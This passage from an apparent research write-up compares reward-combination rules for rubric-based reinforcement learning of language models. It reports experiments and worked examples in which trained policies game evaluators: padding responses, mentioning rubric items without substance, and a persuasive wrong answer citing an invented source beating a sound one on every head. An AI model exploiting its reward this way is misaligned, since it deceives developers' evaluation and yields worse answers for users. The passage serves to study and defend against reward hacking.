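A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the final responses on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how many detailed criteria a response meets, and resembles the training reward. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the response clearly tells a patient to seek emergency care. The scores are averages over three training runs.

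| Training signal | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum improved coverage, but appropriateness fell by more than half. Responses became four times as long, and key advice could appear thousands of characters in. Shortening the responses or changing the weights hardly helped.

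The grouped version applies the minimum rule within each group and adds up the results. It recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of any criterion, which suggests that the combination rule caused part of the damage. The last row shows the paper's own method, which also rewrites the criteria and lists conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. It did no better than asking the judge for one overall score.

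No rule in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained level. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the earlier work attributed this to rubrics that leave out important failures. The combining rule and the missing criteria could both contribute. Changing the rule recovered up to 11 of the 28 points lost, and missing criteria may account for some of the rest. In science, where the criteria ask for specific derivations, changing the rule without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. In writing, the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

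The same work includes a test that developers can run before training, which measures how the reward changes after edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Under the sum, mentioning another rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about as much as that deletion. With the criteria grouped, mentioning the extra item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8.

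*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of ceiling. The judge gives each criterion a positive score if it classifies the response as meeting that criterion and a negative score otherwise, with scores further from zero for greater confidence. For each group of responses, the method sorts all the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians.

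Suppose one response scores 4, 4 and −4 on three criteria, and another scores −4, −4 and 14. The second has the higher sum, 6 against 4, although it meets only one criterion. The scores form two clusters with medians of −4 and 4, and clipping to that range turns the 14 into a 4. The response that meets two criteria then has the higher sum, 4 against −4.

One team trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using three random seeds per method, and evaluated it with a separate critic model. The average score was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with raw rewards, 48.5 with a sigmoid applied and 52.2 with clipping. The test measures overall writing quality, so it doesn't show whether clipping protects one essential criterion.

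In their ranking tests, rescaling the criteria so that meeting any of them was worth the same on average reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling magnifies criteria that the judge separates poorly, along with their noise. Methods that standardize each head separately run a similar risk. Converting the scores to pass or fail was much worse, at 31.4%, because it produced many ties.

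Gates work best with a pass mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a pass mark with a detailed weighted score. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise the response keeps its weighted score. This preserves distinctions among acceptable responses, but the judge still decides which ones are acceptable.

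### A wrong answer that beats the right one on every head

All the rules depend on the heads giving the right answer a better score in some respect. Suppose the policy rewrites answer D, which is wrong and cites an invented source, in a calmer and more persuasive style, and both heads now give it 0.9. Answer A, which is sound and polite, still scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone, so it no longer has an advantage on either head.

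| Rule | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum with tone capped at 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Tone, if accuracy is at least 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gate with a pass mark of 0.7 and λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

A priority order also ranks D above A, whichever head comes first. So does any sum with positive weights, even if the weights change during training.

The argument doesn't depend on these particular formulas. Call a rule *increasing* if raising one head's score never lowers the training signal. Write the rule as f(accuracy, tone). Starting from A's scores, raise accuracy to 0.9 and then tone to 0.9:

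f(0.7, 0.6) ≤ f(0.9, 0.6) ≤ f(0.9, 0.9)

Every increasing rule therefore ranks D at least as high as A. Tuning the weights, caps or thresholds can at best produce a tie.

A rule that isn't increasing can rank A above D. One such rule rewards answers for scoring close to targets of 0.7 and 0.6, which D overshoots. But a truly better answer might also score 0.9 on both heads and would get the same penalty. The policy could also weaken D until its scores match A's. If the targets apply only to averages, the policy could meet both without changing D, by giving D 61% of the time, the correct but blunt answer C 17% of the time, and a rude, wrong answer that scores zero on both heads the remaining 22%.

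Disagreement between several accuracy heads can be a warning sign. Suppose five heads each give A 0.7, while four give D 0.75 and the fifth gives it 1.5. D scores higher than A on every head, with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. A variance penalty with λ = 3 lowers D's score to 0.63, below A's. The penalty approximates an exact pessimistic formula from Hahami and colleagues, but that formula increases with each head's score, so it would still rank D first. If all five heads gave D 0.9, the variance penalty would be zero.

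Limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model can help if D is rare at the start. Suppose the starting model produces A 20% of the time and D 0.1% of the time, and the policy is trained on the sum of the rewards. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy still produces A about 1.3 times as often as D. Halving the weight makes D about 110 times as likely as A.

Combining this limit with ceilings works better. If scores above 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone add nothing to the reward, A and D tie, and A remains 200 times as likely as D. However, training then no longer rewards real improvements beyond those scores.

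Shang and colleagues prove that, even without a KL penalty, reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses have little effect on training for a limited time. But the starting probability of those responses must be exponentially small in the length of training. In Li and colleagues' runs, the untrained 1.7B model gave short responses 2.4% of the time and negative answers 0.7% of the time, and training on the summed rewards raised both to nearly 100%. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 didn't prevent this, and a weight of 1 stopped the model from learning.

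The remaining option is to improve the evaluators. If a source check lowers D's accuracy score to 0.2, the minimum again selects A. The plain sum selects B, the flattering but wrong answer, because B still has the highest total. The choice of rule therefore matters even with a better accuracy evaluator.

Retraining the evaluator alongside the policy may expose more answers like D. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that the two can end up with the same blind spots.

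### Which rule suits which exploit

The table combines the experiments and worked examples for five kinds of exploitation. An "easy valid head" measures something real that is easier to achieve than the main goal. A head "valid up to a point" is reliable only below its proxy point. In the last column, a bad answer scores higher than a good one on every head.

| Rule | Easy valid head | Random error in a head | Head valid up to a point | Flawed primary head | All heads fooled |
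|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Often fails when goals conflict | Other heads dilute it | Fails | Other heads may offset it | Fails |
| Minimum | Pays nothing extra for the easy head, but training can get stuck | One low error can hide a good answer | Helps while another head scores lower | Helps if a sound head scores lower | Fails |
| Ceiling or exact target | Little help with pass-or-fail heads | Doesn't correct it | Helps if the threshold is accurate | Limits the gain from high scores | Limits the gain, but also blocks real improvement |
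| Floor under the primary head | Helps, especially if every response must meet it | Causes mistakes near the threshold | Leaves other heads free to rise | Fails | Fails |
| Strict priority order | Protects the top head | Tiny errors can decide the ranking | Fails if that head is at the top | Fails | Fails |
| Gate | Best results in tests with exact checks | Errors in the primary head wrongly grant or deny the bonus | Limits the damage to answers that pass | Fails | Fails |
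| Separate standardization or adaptive weights | Mixed results | Can magnify it | Fails | Can raise or lower its influence | Fails |
| Ensemble mean or variance penalty | Doesn't address it | Helps most if errors are independent | Helps if the heads start to disagree | Helps if several primary heads err differently | Fails when the heads agree |
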